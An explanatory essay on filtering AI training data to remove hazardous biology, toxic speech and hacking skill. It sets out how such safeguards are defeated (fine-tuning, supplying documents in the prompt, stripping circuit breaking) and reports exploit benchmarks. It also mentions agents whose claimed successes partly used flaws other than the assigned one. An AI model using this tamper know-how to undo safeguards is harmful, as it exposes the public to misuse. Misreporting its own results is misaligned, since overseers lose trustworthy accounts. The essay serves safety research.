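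The test made the reading easy because each prompt contained one short passage with the answer and nothing misleading. In a real project, someone would have to find the right papers, judge which ones to trust and combine steps from several. However, the tested models were small and not instruction-tuned, and current models are far better at reading comprehension.

A model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than non-experts, and that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models.

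Physics provides some indirect evidence. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel until its atoms fuse. The average score of Google's Gemma 4 rose from 34.7 without documents to 48.5 with documents from one search system and 49.4 with those from another, because it made fewer serious errors. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 gained little. Even with documents, Gemma 4 scored below the four best models, though the remaining gap may reflect differences in reasoning ability rather than knowledge.

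### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous content, whether that content comes from the weights or the prompt. It therefore protects against supplied documents, which filtering can't do. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the questions in *Deep Ignorance* even when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour and trains the model not to produce it. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

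This protection makes the model less useful to scientists. The questions came from published biology papers, so a model that can't answer them when given the text can't help a scientist read those papers.

The experiment with fine-tuning on Wikipedia text showed that circuit breaking is also easy to remove. The table compares filtered models with and without circuit breaking.

| What the attacker does | Filtering alone | Filtering plus circuit breaking |
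|---|---|---|
| Asks without supplying documents | Near chance | About the same |
| Puts the relevant abstract in the prompt | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model | Resists answering |
| Fine-tunes on hazardous papers | Scores rise but stay below the unfiltered model's | About the same, perhaps slightly better |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the abstract | Defence fails | Defence fails |

No model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with documents. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, so the model can read about the subject again, and the documents supply the facts that filtering kept out.

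Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt weakens the main reason for hoping that filtering would hold, which was that hazardous training data is hard to collect. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of specialist papers to teach a filtered model the missing subject. Someone who relies on the prompt needs only the documents for the task at hand, and fine-tuning on harmless text may be enough to remove the circuit-breaking defence first.

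For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use material, which is useful for both legitimate work and serious harm, out of its training data and keep it in a separate database. The company could then let the model search the database only when working for trusted users. A developer that publishes weights can't restrict access this way, because anyone can connect the model to any documents.

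### Training the subject back in

The *Deep Ignorance* team did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. In its summary, EleutherAI describes the models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, and says the team hoped this resistance would be enough against people who have little data.

Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100, provided the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, which some attackers don't. Data was not an obstacle in their own work on proteins, because they had filtered a public database and could train on the viral sequences they had removed.

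The cost also depends on which ability the attacker wants back. For Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model, matching the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of computing (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Recovering the ability to rank the effects of mutations, which is closer to what a laboratory would use the model for, took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23 at the prices they assumed. An attacker may therefore recover a useful skill well before recovering everything the filter removed.

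### Whether the model adds anything

In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues argued that a filtered model supplied with harmful documents would probably offer limited extra help, because someone with a search tool that finds such documents could use it without the model. O'Brien took a similar view of fine-tuning at the time, since an attacker who has the data to retrain a model can also read that data.

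There is now evidence against the reply's assumption that finding the documents is the hard part and that the model does little more than look things up. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

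The tasks were computer-based, so the study doesn't show whether the novices could have done the laboratory work. It also doesn't separate the models' knowledge from their skill at explaining and applying information. Filtering would remove some of that knowledge but leave most of the skill.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien withdrew the argument, writing that it had relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025, which gave no obvious advantage to someone who already had search tools or the relevant data. A year later, although O'Brien knew how to code, Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock were still an enormous help. If agents help that much in a field the user knows well, a model is still useful to someone who already has the documents. This is one researcher's experience with machine learning, not a measurement in biology, but it fits what the novices' scores suggest.

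O'Brien also concluded that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still fine-tune them or put the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had reported these limits, but O'Brien worried that its account was too optimistic. In hindsight, O'Brien thought the paper should have stressed how filtering fails once the weights are public, rather than how much filtering can do.

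O'Brien argued that a robust safeguard must stop a model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when the information is supplied in the prompt. No known technique does both, and O'Brien doubted that scaling up existing ones would be enough. Strict filtering might work for a while, but not as models improve. O'Brien feared that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, and urged developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper resistance immediately. O'Brien was also concerned for open models themselves, because outside safety researchers study them and may increasingly rely on them for labour.

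### Replies to O'Brien

One commenter had seen little about filtering from developers of open models and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. The survey by Casper and colleagues partly supports that impression. They read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six reports mentioned curating data for safety, but two of those gave it no more than three sentences, and only IBM's had a dedicated section. Some of the passages were about later training rather than pretraining. Developers may do more than they report, but few described filtering in any detail.

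Another commenter thought the concern misplaced because companies that advertise filtering generally release weak models to win goodwill for being open. O'Brien disagreed, citing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks. O'Brien also thought Moonshot's results for its filtering looked weak, which the headlines had not reflected. The commenter doubted the comparison with Fable and expected the weights Moonshot was due to release the following month to be less impressive than the model it was demonstrating.

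One commenter had become more optimistic about filtering. The discussion also included a remark by Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at an October 2026 hearing with the UK AI Security Institute why developers need to train models on everything when the public sector might want them for very specific tasks. A narrow model would be easier to contain, but this doesn't help with the general-purpose models that the leading open-weight developers release.

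### Working out the missing facts

A filtered model might also reconstruct what it was never taught. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, a commenter argued that a model with no concept of a bomb could still know enough physics and chemistry to design one if someone asked for a small device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. On this view, ordinary text contains "shadows" of the removed knowledge, such as engineering principles, accounts of experiments, and mentions of bombs in novels and news stories, and the only way to prevent reconstruction is to remove so much science or reasoning ability that the model becomes far less useful. Another commenter thought that a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very smart.

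The first commenter conceded that reconstructing the missing knowledge resembles innovation, which language models had been bad at until then. Models have since become much better at original problem-solving, so that weakness is now less reassuring.

Research on unlearning gives the argument a more exact form. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), K is the set of facts a model holds, U is the set that unlearning removes, and R is a set of rules for drawing conclusions. A target fact k is deeply unlearned only if

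k does not follow from K \ U by the rules in R

where K \ U means the facts that remain. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Ana is Carl's grandmother but leaves the facts that Ana is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother. The model can still deduce the deleted fact, so the unlearning is only superficial. To fix this, the developer has to work backwards from the target to the facts that support it, and then choose which of those to remove, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains.

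A data filter would likewise have to remove both the dangerous conclusion and enough of the supporting facts to keep the model from inferring it. With family relationships, deleting one more fact may be enough. In biology, many of the supporting facts are in undergraduate textbooks, and removing them would make the model much worse at ordinary science.

Models can combine scattered evidence of this kind without seeing it all in one prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could give its definition. But these answers were short, and the first model already knew a lot about Paris.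 A laboratory procedure has many steps, and a filtered model would have to work out each one without having seen the procedure described.

A closer parallel is the 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described in *Introducing talkie*, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether such models, which had never seen a programming language, could learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the old-text models solved far fewer than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model turned a function that encoded a cipher into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with model size. The researchers also want to find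 out whether such models can arrive at inventions made after 1930, but have not reported a test.

Levine and colleagues' project also shows how hard it would be to prove that a model had reconstructed missing knowledge. They filtered out documents that seemed too recent, but their model could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, which had leaked in through misdated documents or later additions to old ones. If a filtered model produced a dangerous fact, researchers would have to rule out a leak before concluding that the model had reconstructed it.

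Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a strong reasoning model trained on filtered data can reconstruct the removed knowledge. The old-text models had far less relevant background than a modern filtered model would have, and no training in long reasoning, so their poor results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, how much data this would take and of what quality, and how the answer changes as models grow.

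### Gaps in the research

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems for open-weight models. To study the effect of giving a model documents, they want researchers to compare models that know a subject with models that don't, using the same search tools and realistic, complex tasks for both. They also want safeguards against search tools to survive tampering, but no one has yet built safeguards that do.

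Researchers have suggested that developers could make safeguards last longer by running tamper-resistant training for much longer or starting it during pretraining. Developers could also study models that truly lack knowledge of a subject, such as the filtered ones EleutherAI released, to learn how that lack of knowledge appears inside a network, and then train other models towards the same state. Some researchers have instead tried giving models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but these beliefs often fail to carry over to new situations, and O'Brien's team had little success with them.

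Most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning, but a model's safety can also be weakened by merging it with another model, compressing it, deleting some of its weights, or training a new model on its outputs. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested tamper-resistant methods against attackers who deliberately use these techniques.

Outsiders also have no practical way to confirm that a developer left out a certain kind of data. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove this without revealing the training data, but they would take far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

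Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear that anyone can make a model tamper-resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, since fine-tuning attacks take so little time and money. Private companies have limited incentives to do the research, because it is a risky investment and any safeguard it produces will withstand only a certain amount of tampering.

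## Filtering toxic language is a different problem

"Harmful content" covers two very different kinds of text: dangerous technical knowledge, such as which mutations let a virus spread through the air, and toxic speech, meaning insults, hate and abuse. Developers were filtering toxic speech out of training data years before researchers tried to remove weapons-related biology, but filtering toxic speech has had more mixed results.

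If a model's training data doesn't include a fact, such as which mutation matters, the model has to guess. Toxic speech, however, is a manner of writing that uses common words. Every word of "people like you are vermin" also appears in novels and news reports, so a model trained without any hate forums can still produce the sentence.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues use this difference to explain why filtering worked on biology when other researchers had found that removing toxic text could leave a model less safe. They hypothesize that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. They don't expect it to suppress what they call propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these require no particular facts.

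Image generators offer a parallel. In *No Safe Dose*, models trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe ones, at rates of 9.6% in one setup and 23.1% in another. The paper's explanation is that a model can combine parts of safe images into an unsafe one. Fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate further.

### Filters and minority speech

Early toxicity filters were word lists. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, left out every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Many later filters use classifiers, and researchers often rely on Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, not how severe the abuse is.

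Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that the labels used to train such classifiers are biased. The people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect and the words themselves as signs of abuse.

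Xu and colleagues didn't filter pretraining data. They took GPT-2 and made it less toxic by fine-tuning it on harmless comments, by steering its output with two different methods, or by generating ten replies and keeping the least toxic. They then measured how well it predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity:

P = e^L

where L is the average penalty per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other, the model's perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English to nearly 400 times at the strongest setting. When people compared the models' continuations of tweets, every detoxified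 model was more likely to change the subject if the tweet was in African-American English.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage from filtering the training data itself. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on versions without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt would be toxic fell from 87% to 41%.

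That reduction required discarding a lot of text and made the model worse at predicting text. Only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher on Perspective, meaning they are more likely toxic than not, and the strictest filter removed roughly 130 documents for each of these. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.2 on the least toxic documents and 2.5 on the most toxic. An output filter on the unfiltered model, which generated up to four continuations and stopped when a classifier passed one, cut the 87% to 31%, a larger reduction than filtering the training data achieved. However, only a hosted service can enforce an output filter.

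Filtering also worsened the models' predictions more for text by or about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for the sentences about women. Before filtering, text about Hispanic Americans was easier to predict than text about European Americans, but its predictions worsened the most of any ethnic group's. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents, than for tweets in White-aligned English.

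Human raters agreed that filtering had made the models' output less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Some of these filters still have the same problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters on English web text and studied 72,659 sentences that at least one of them flagged. The word list from C4 flagged 76.8% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the two classifiers in the audit flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. Much of the bias therefore depends on which filter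 a developer picks.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be quite different. One of the newer classifiers that developers use to check chatbot conversations also found 2,948 toxic or demeaning sentences that all four filters had missed.

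### Producing abuse and recognising it

A model trained on little abusive text may also be bad at detecting it, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a forum. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on data that differed in age, sources and filtering. They fine-tuned each model on every test task, so any remaining differences came from pretraining.

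Removing more toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. Filtering also hurt performance on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. Removing documents that scored above 0.7 left 86% of the data and lowered question-answering results by an average of 1.2%. A threshold of 0.3 left 61% of the data and lowered the results by 2.7%.

Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may have hurt the models, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they instead removed the *least* toxic 8% of the data, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity on every test set.

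One reason may be that toxic text is often well written. In the Pile, a dataset assembled from 22 sources, books were the most profane and sexually explicit part, but also among the best written according to an automated quality score. Removing them reduced toxic output more than removing any other source, but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. Filtering out low-quality text made models better at most tasks but more toxic.

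Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and to reduce toxic output in later training. This advice suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one, whose users can undo the later training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this idea further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They reasoned from earlier experiments, including the one with preference training on GPT-2, that if post-training can't remove toxicity, it may be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly so that a developer can find and suppress it.

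Their explanation relies on how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, but the network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i by its closest neighbour:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept by 0.8. Pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the harmless concept, which damages ordinary writing. If the overlap is 0.4, the side effect is only 4 units. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap dropped sharply as the researchers added examples of it.

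To test this on language models, they trained versions of Olmo, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They then tried to detoxify each model with several methods, including steering, which shifts activity in 30 selected parts of the network away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

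| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic, though the improvement was very small for fine-tuning on good examples. The strongest steering damaged the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the C4 model's. A fairer comparison is between strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model, which left them about equally good at predicting text. The C4 model then had a toxicity score of 19.8, and the 4chan model 8.2. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10%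 of the training data.

The evidence for resistance to attack is weaker. With strong steering, an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80% for both models. The researchers did not try to fine-tune the toxicity back in. Anyone with the 4chan model's weights could also run it without steering, and it would then be the more toxic of the two.

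### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) began with the same weakness of post-training but concluded that the model should learn about harmful material in a safe form from the start. They used classifiers to rate the harmfulness of web text from 0 (safe) to 5, counting fraud, malware and violence as well as abuse, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data.

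They had a language model rewrite the milder harmful text. In one example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. From the worst text, they made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those into short moral lessons. They also inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages so that a model trained on them would learn to predict the marker near such text. When that model writes, a modified text-generation program considers several possible continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

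All the models went through the same post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and afterward nearly all the models refused almost all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary math problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All the text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
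| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of milder harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus markers and the modified program | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. All the improvement came from what they added. The result in the last row depends on the user's cooperation, since someone running the weights can choose the ordinary program instead. The 20.0% is therefore a better guide to an open-weight release, but it measures resistance to harmless fine-tuning, not to someone trying to remove the refusals.

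### Whether the two results conflict

Both teams agree that only removing harmful text is a poor way to make a model behave well. Li and colleagues instead add raw abuse and suppress it afterwards, while Maini and colleagues mostly replace harmful text with explanations and refusals and label what remains. Li and colleagues mainly measured how abusive a model's writing was, and Maini and colleagues measured whether it complied with harmful requests. Neither team tried the other's method, so the results don't show which works better.

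A follow-up by some of the *Safety Pretraining* researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), helps reconcile the two explanations. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and markers at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They trained another model on safe text alone. Immediately after pretraining, the safe-only model was the least safe under ordinary use, and those given the added material partway through were the safest. When the models were run with the program that avoids the marker, starting earlier worked best.

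The models that received this material earlier also separated safe from harmful text more clearly in their internal activity. Li and colleagues had found a similar improvement after adding 4chan text. Both findings suggest that a model is better at avoiding harmful behaviour when it represents that behaviour clearly, whether it learned to do so from abusive text or from explanations of abuse. But Sam and colleagues used the same model size and much of the same data as the earlier study, so their result does not independently confirm it.

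Developers can also combine filtering with later safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers filtered the pretraining data and then trained a separate version of the model for safety. They trained the final model to imitate both that version and one trained for ability.

### Attacking a model filtered for toxicity

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and also tried adversarial prompts and changes to the models' internal activity. GPT-4o judged the replies to 250 other requests on whether the model complied and how correct and specific its answer was.

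The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the idea that toxicity and compliance are ways of behaving, which a model can pick up from a few examples, whereas a few documents supply only the facts they contain. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

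The contrast with biology, where filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, is striking, but the studies differed in other ways too. The biology models were four times as large and had no instruction tuning, and the attackers used different data. The harmful requests also tested some knowledge along with willingness, since correctly answering a request for a weapon requires knowing how to make one. To isolate the effect of the type of filtering, researchers would have to test both kinds of filter on the same model with the same attacks, which none of these studies did.

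## Hacking skill and other knowledge that is both useful and dangerous

Hacking skill, like toxic speech, is hard to remove by filtering training data. A model can produce toxic speech from ordinary words, and most of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming. The biology that filters target is mainly in specialist papers, but knowledge of how programs fail is found in textbooks, bug reports, software updates and the code itself. Most people who use that knowledge want to make software safer.

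### One skill with two uses

Suppose a mail server reserves 64 bytes of memory for a sender's name but copies in every byte the sender transmits, so a longer name overwrites the adjacent memory. A defender and an attacker both have to read the code closely enough to notice the missing length check. Their work differs only after that, when the defender adds the check and the attacker writes a name that overwrites something useful.

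OpenAI used AI agents to find, exploit and patch flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in mid-October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of agents picked out the 7% of the kernel that mattered most for security and that users with few privileges could reach. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours, and a third triggered 1,724 of them. Other agents then wrote working exploits, here programs that use a flaw to take full control of the machine, for 948 distinct flaws at about $1,279 each. The system also wrote a patch for every flaw.

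The exploits were part of the defensive work. OpenAI had far more candidate bugs than people could review, and a working exploit showed which ones the kernel's maintainers should look at first. The agents needed little guidance about particular flaws. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, and human reviewers found that 20 of those had used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned.

Dangerous text is much harder to filter out in hacking than in biology. *Deep Ignorance* could include "filoviruses" in its list of filter terms because few harmless documents use the word. A description of a missing length check looks much the same in a patch note, a university lecture and a hacking guide.

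Missing facts are also less of an obstacle in hacking, because an attacker often has a copy of the target program and can put its code in the prompt. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering barely hinders a model that can read the relevant documents, and in hacking the most relevant document is the target program's code.

Reinforcement learning gives the model another way to pick up the skill. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, just as it can check whether a repaired program passes its tests. Even if a developer drops every exploit task, ordinary coding tasks still reward the model for reading unfamiliar code, guessing why it fails, testing the guess and trying again.

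Part of the skill is more specialised. Modern systems have protections that would stop a crude attack on the mail server, and most programmers never use the techniques needed to get past them. OpenAI's agents used ten such techniques that outside specialists had not seen before. Filtering is most likely to work on this specialised knowledge, because a developer can remove material on defeating protections and keep material on finding and repairing flaws.

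### What Moonshot removed

The fullest public example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Because Moonshot started from K3 instead of pretraining a new model, K3.1 Pro began with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the researchers filtered the data from the first training step.

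Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's explanation that the skill was unintended and came from security text in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training) and security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mix. Moonshot therefore removed both for the open release. According to The Indian Express, the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

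To measure the effect, the company compared the release with a version trained similarly but without the removal. Its in-house test, xdev-bench-hard, uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs many web services. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs its own code in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It gets up to three tries, with no strict limit on time or output length. Antipov (2026) points out in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that a score of 81% therefore does not mean the model can break into eight programs out of ten.

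The scores below are Moonshot's own. They come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, except GLM-5.3's, which comes from the results table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
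| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

### Reading 81.0% against 90.5%

The drop is 9.5 percentage points, but the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Which of these matters depends on what an attacker is trying to do.

An attacker who can retry, or move on to another flaw, loses little. If a single try succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

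1 − (1 − s)³

Setting this to 0.905 gives an s of about 54%, and setting it to 0.810 gives about 43%. An attacker would then need about 2.4 tries per flaw on average with the released model, compared with 1.8 with the other version. These estimates assume that every task is equally hard and that the tries are independent, which is surely not quite true.

The drop in success is larger for an attack that needs several steps in a row. The chance that five such tasks all succeed falls from 61% (0.905⁵) to 35%.

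The new model scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, K3, and would have scored 57.2 points higher if the security material had not been removed. The removal therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement. By comparison, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of its model's lead over guessing on the harder biosecurity questions.

The test may also be too small to measure a gap of this size well. All five scores in the table match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17, 12 and 7 solved. They would also match a test of 42 tasks, but only if every model had solved an even number. If there were 21 tasks, the versions with and without the security material differ by only two. They would then have six failures between them, and if those failures had been split at random, the version with the security material would have had two or fewer about one time in three. The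 drop is in the expected direction, but its size is very uncertain.

The result looks better when measured against Moonshot's own aim, which was to stay behind the frontier. On this test, the removal took its model from above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro trailed proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download.

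Moonshot attributes most of the rise in hacking skill since K3 to better general programming, debugging and persistence over long tasks. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of hacking skill but does not stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. The evidence fits this conclusion, but also two less discouraging explanations. K3 may have learned a lot about hacking in pretraining, and the extra reinforcement learning may have taught the new model to use it. Or Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot. This is hard to judge because, as Maier notes, the launch post gives no details of the training data. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to filter out security material from the start of pretraining and then train the model just as hard on ordinary code.

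### What outside testers found

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi-K3.1-Pro in early November. Its download page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence specific to the model.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests, according to Colville. Unlike Alibaba's Qwen, the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. British and American government testers had reported similar results for the earlier Kimi K3, whose safeguards, NIST said, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Protection in this release therefore came mostly from removing dangerous material, with little from refusals.

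K3.1 Pro trailed the leading hosted models on the two public hacking benchmarks in Moonshot's table. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 83.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 20.7 on the harder ExploitGym, about half of GPT-6 Astra's 42.4. The table has no scores on these tests for the version with the security material, so it doesn't show how removing that material affected performance on them.

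K3.1 Pro did badly on a harder practical test. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security firm Hacktron gave five models an exploit for serious flaws found in the PHP programming language in October. The exploit worked on one server setup, and the models had to adapt it to another, a realistic installation of the software behind Wikipedia. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open-weight models all failed. GLM-5.3 got an exploit working on its own copy of the setup but not on the remote target. K3.1 Pro ran for more than 18 hours at a cost of about $120, slightly more than Mythos's, and never completed the first step, which was to make the server leak part of its memory.

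That test covers one task, with one reported run per model and no comparison with the unfiltered version. K3.1 Pro did worse than GLM-5.3, which it had easily beaten on Moonshot's test, so neither result ranks them reliably. Still, in Hacktron's wider experience, open-weight models handle common web flaws cheaply but rarely manage difficult ones without constant help. If so, a filter may matter most for the hardest exploits, where general coding ability has not yet been enough.

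No outside tester has reported trying to train the removed skill back in, which is the most important test for open weights. Antipov noted at the launch that nobody knew how hard it would be. The model's size will deter some people, since its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at standard precision and 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. The cost of fine-tuning it can't be estimated from the runs on small models that cost about $50. But anyone equipped to fine-tune a model this large can probably also assemble hacking exercises, because public vulnerability records describe thousands of real flaws and a computer can check the answers.

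### Alibaba and Tencent

Two larger Chinese companies also limited their models' hacking ability that autumn. They acted after their government had proposed controls on exporting such technology, so safety may not have been the only motive. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones.

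Tencent released Hy4 on November 4. According to Sunil and Baptista in The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited security training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. They report that it excluded exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

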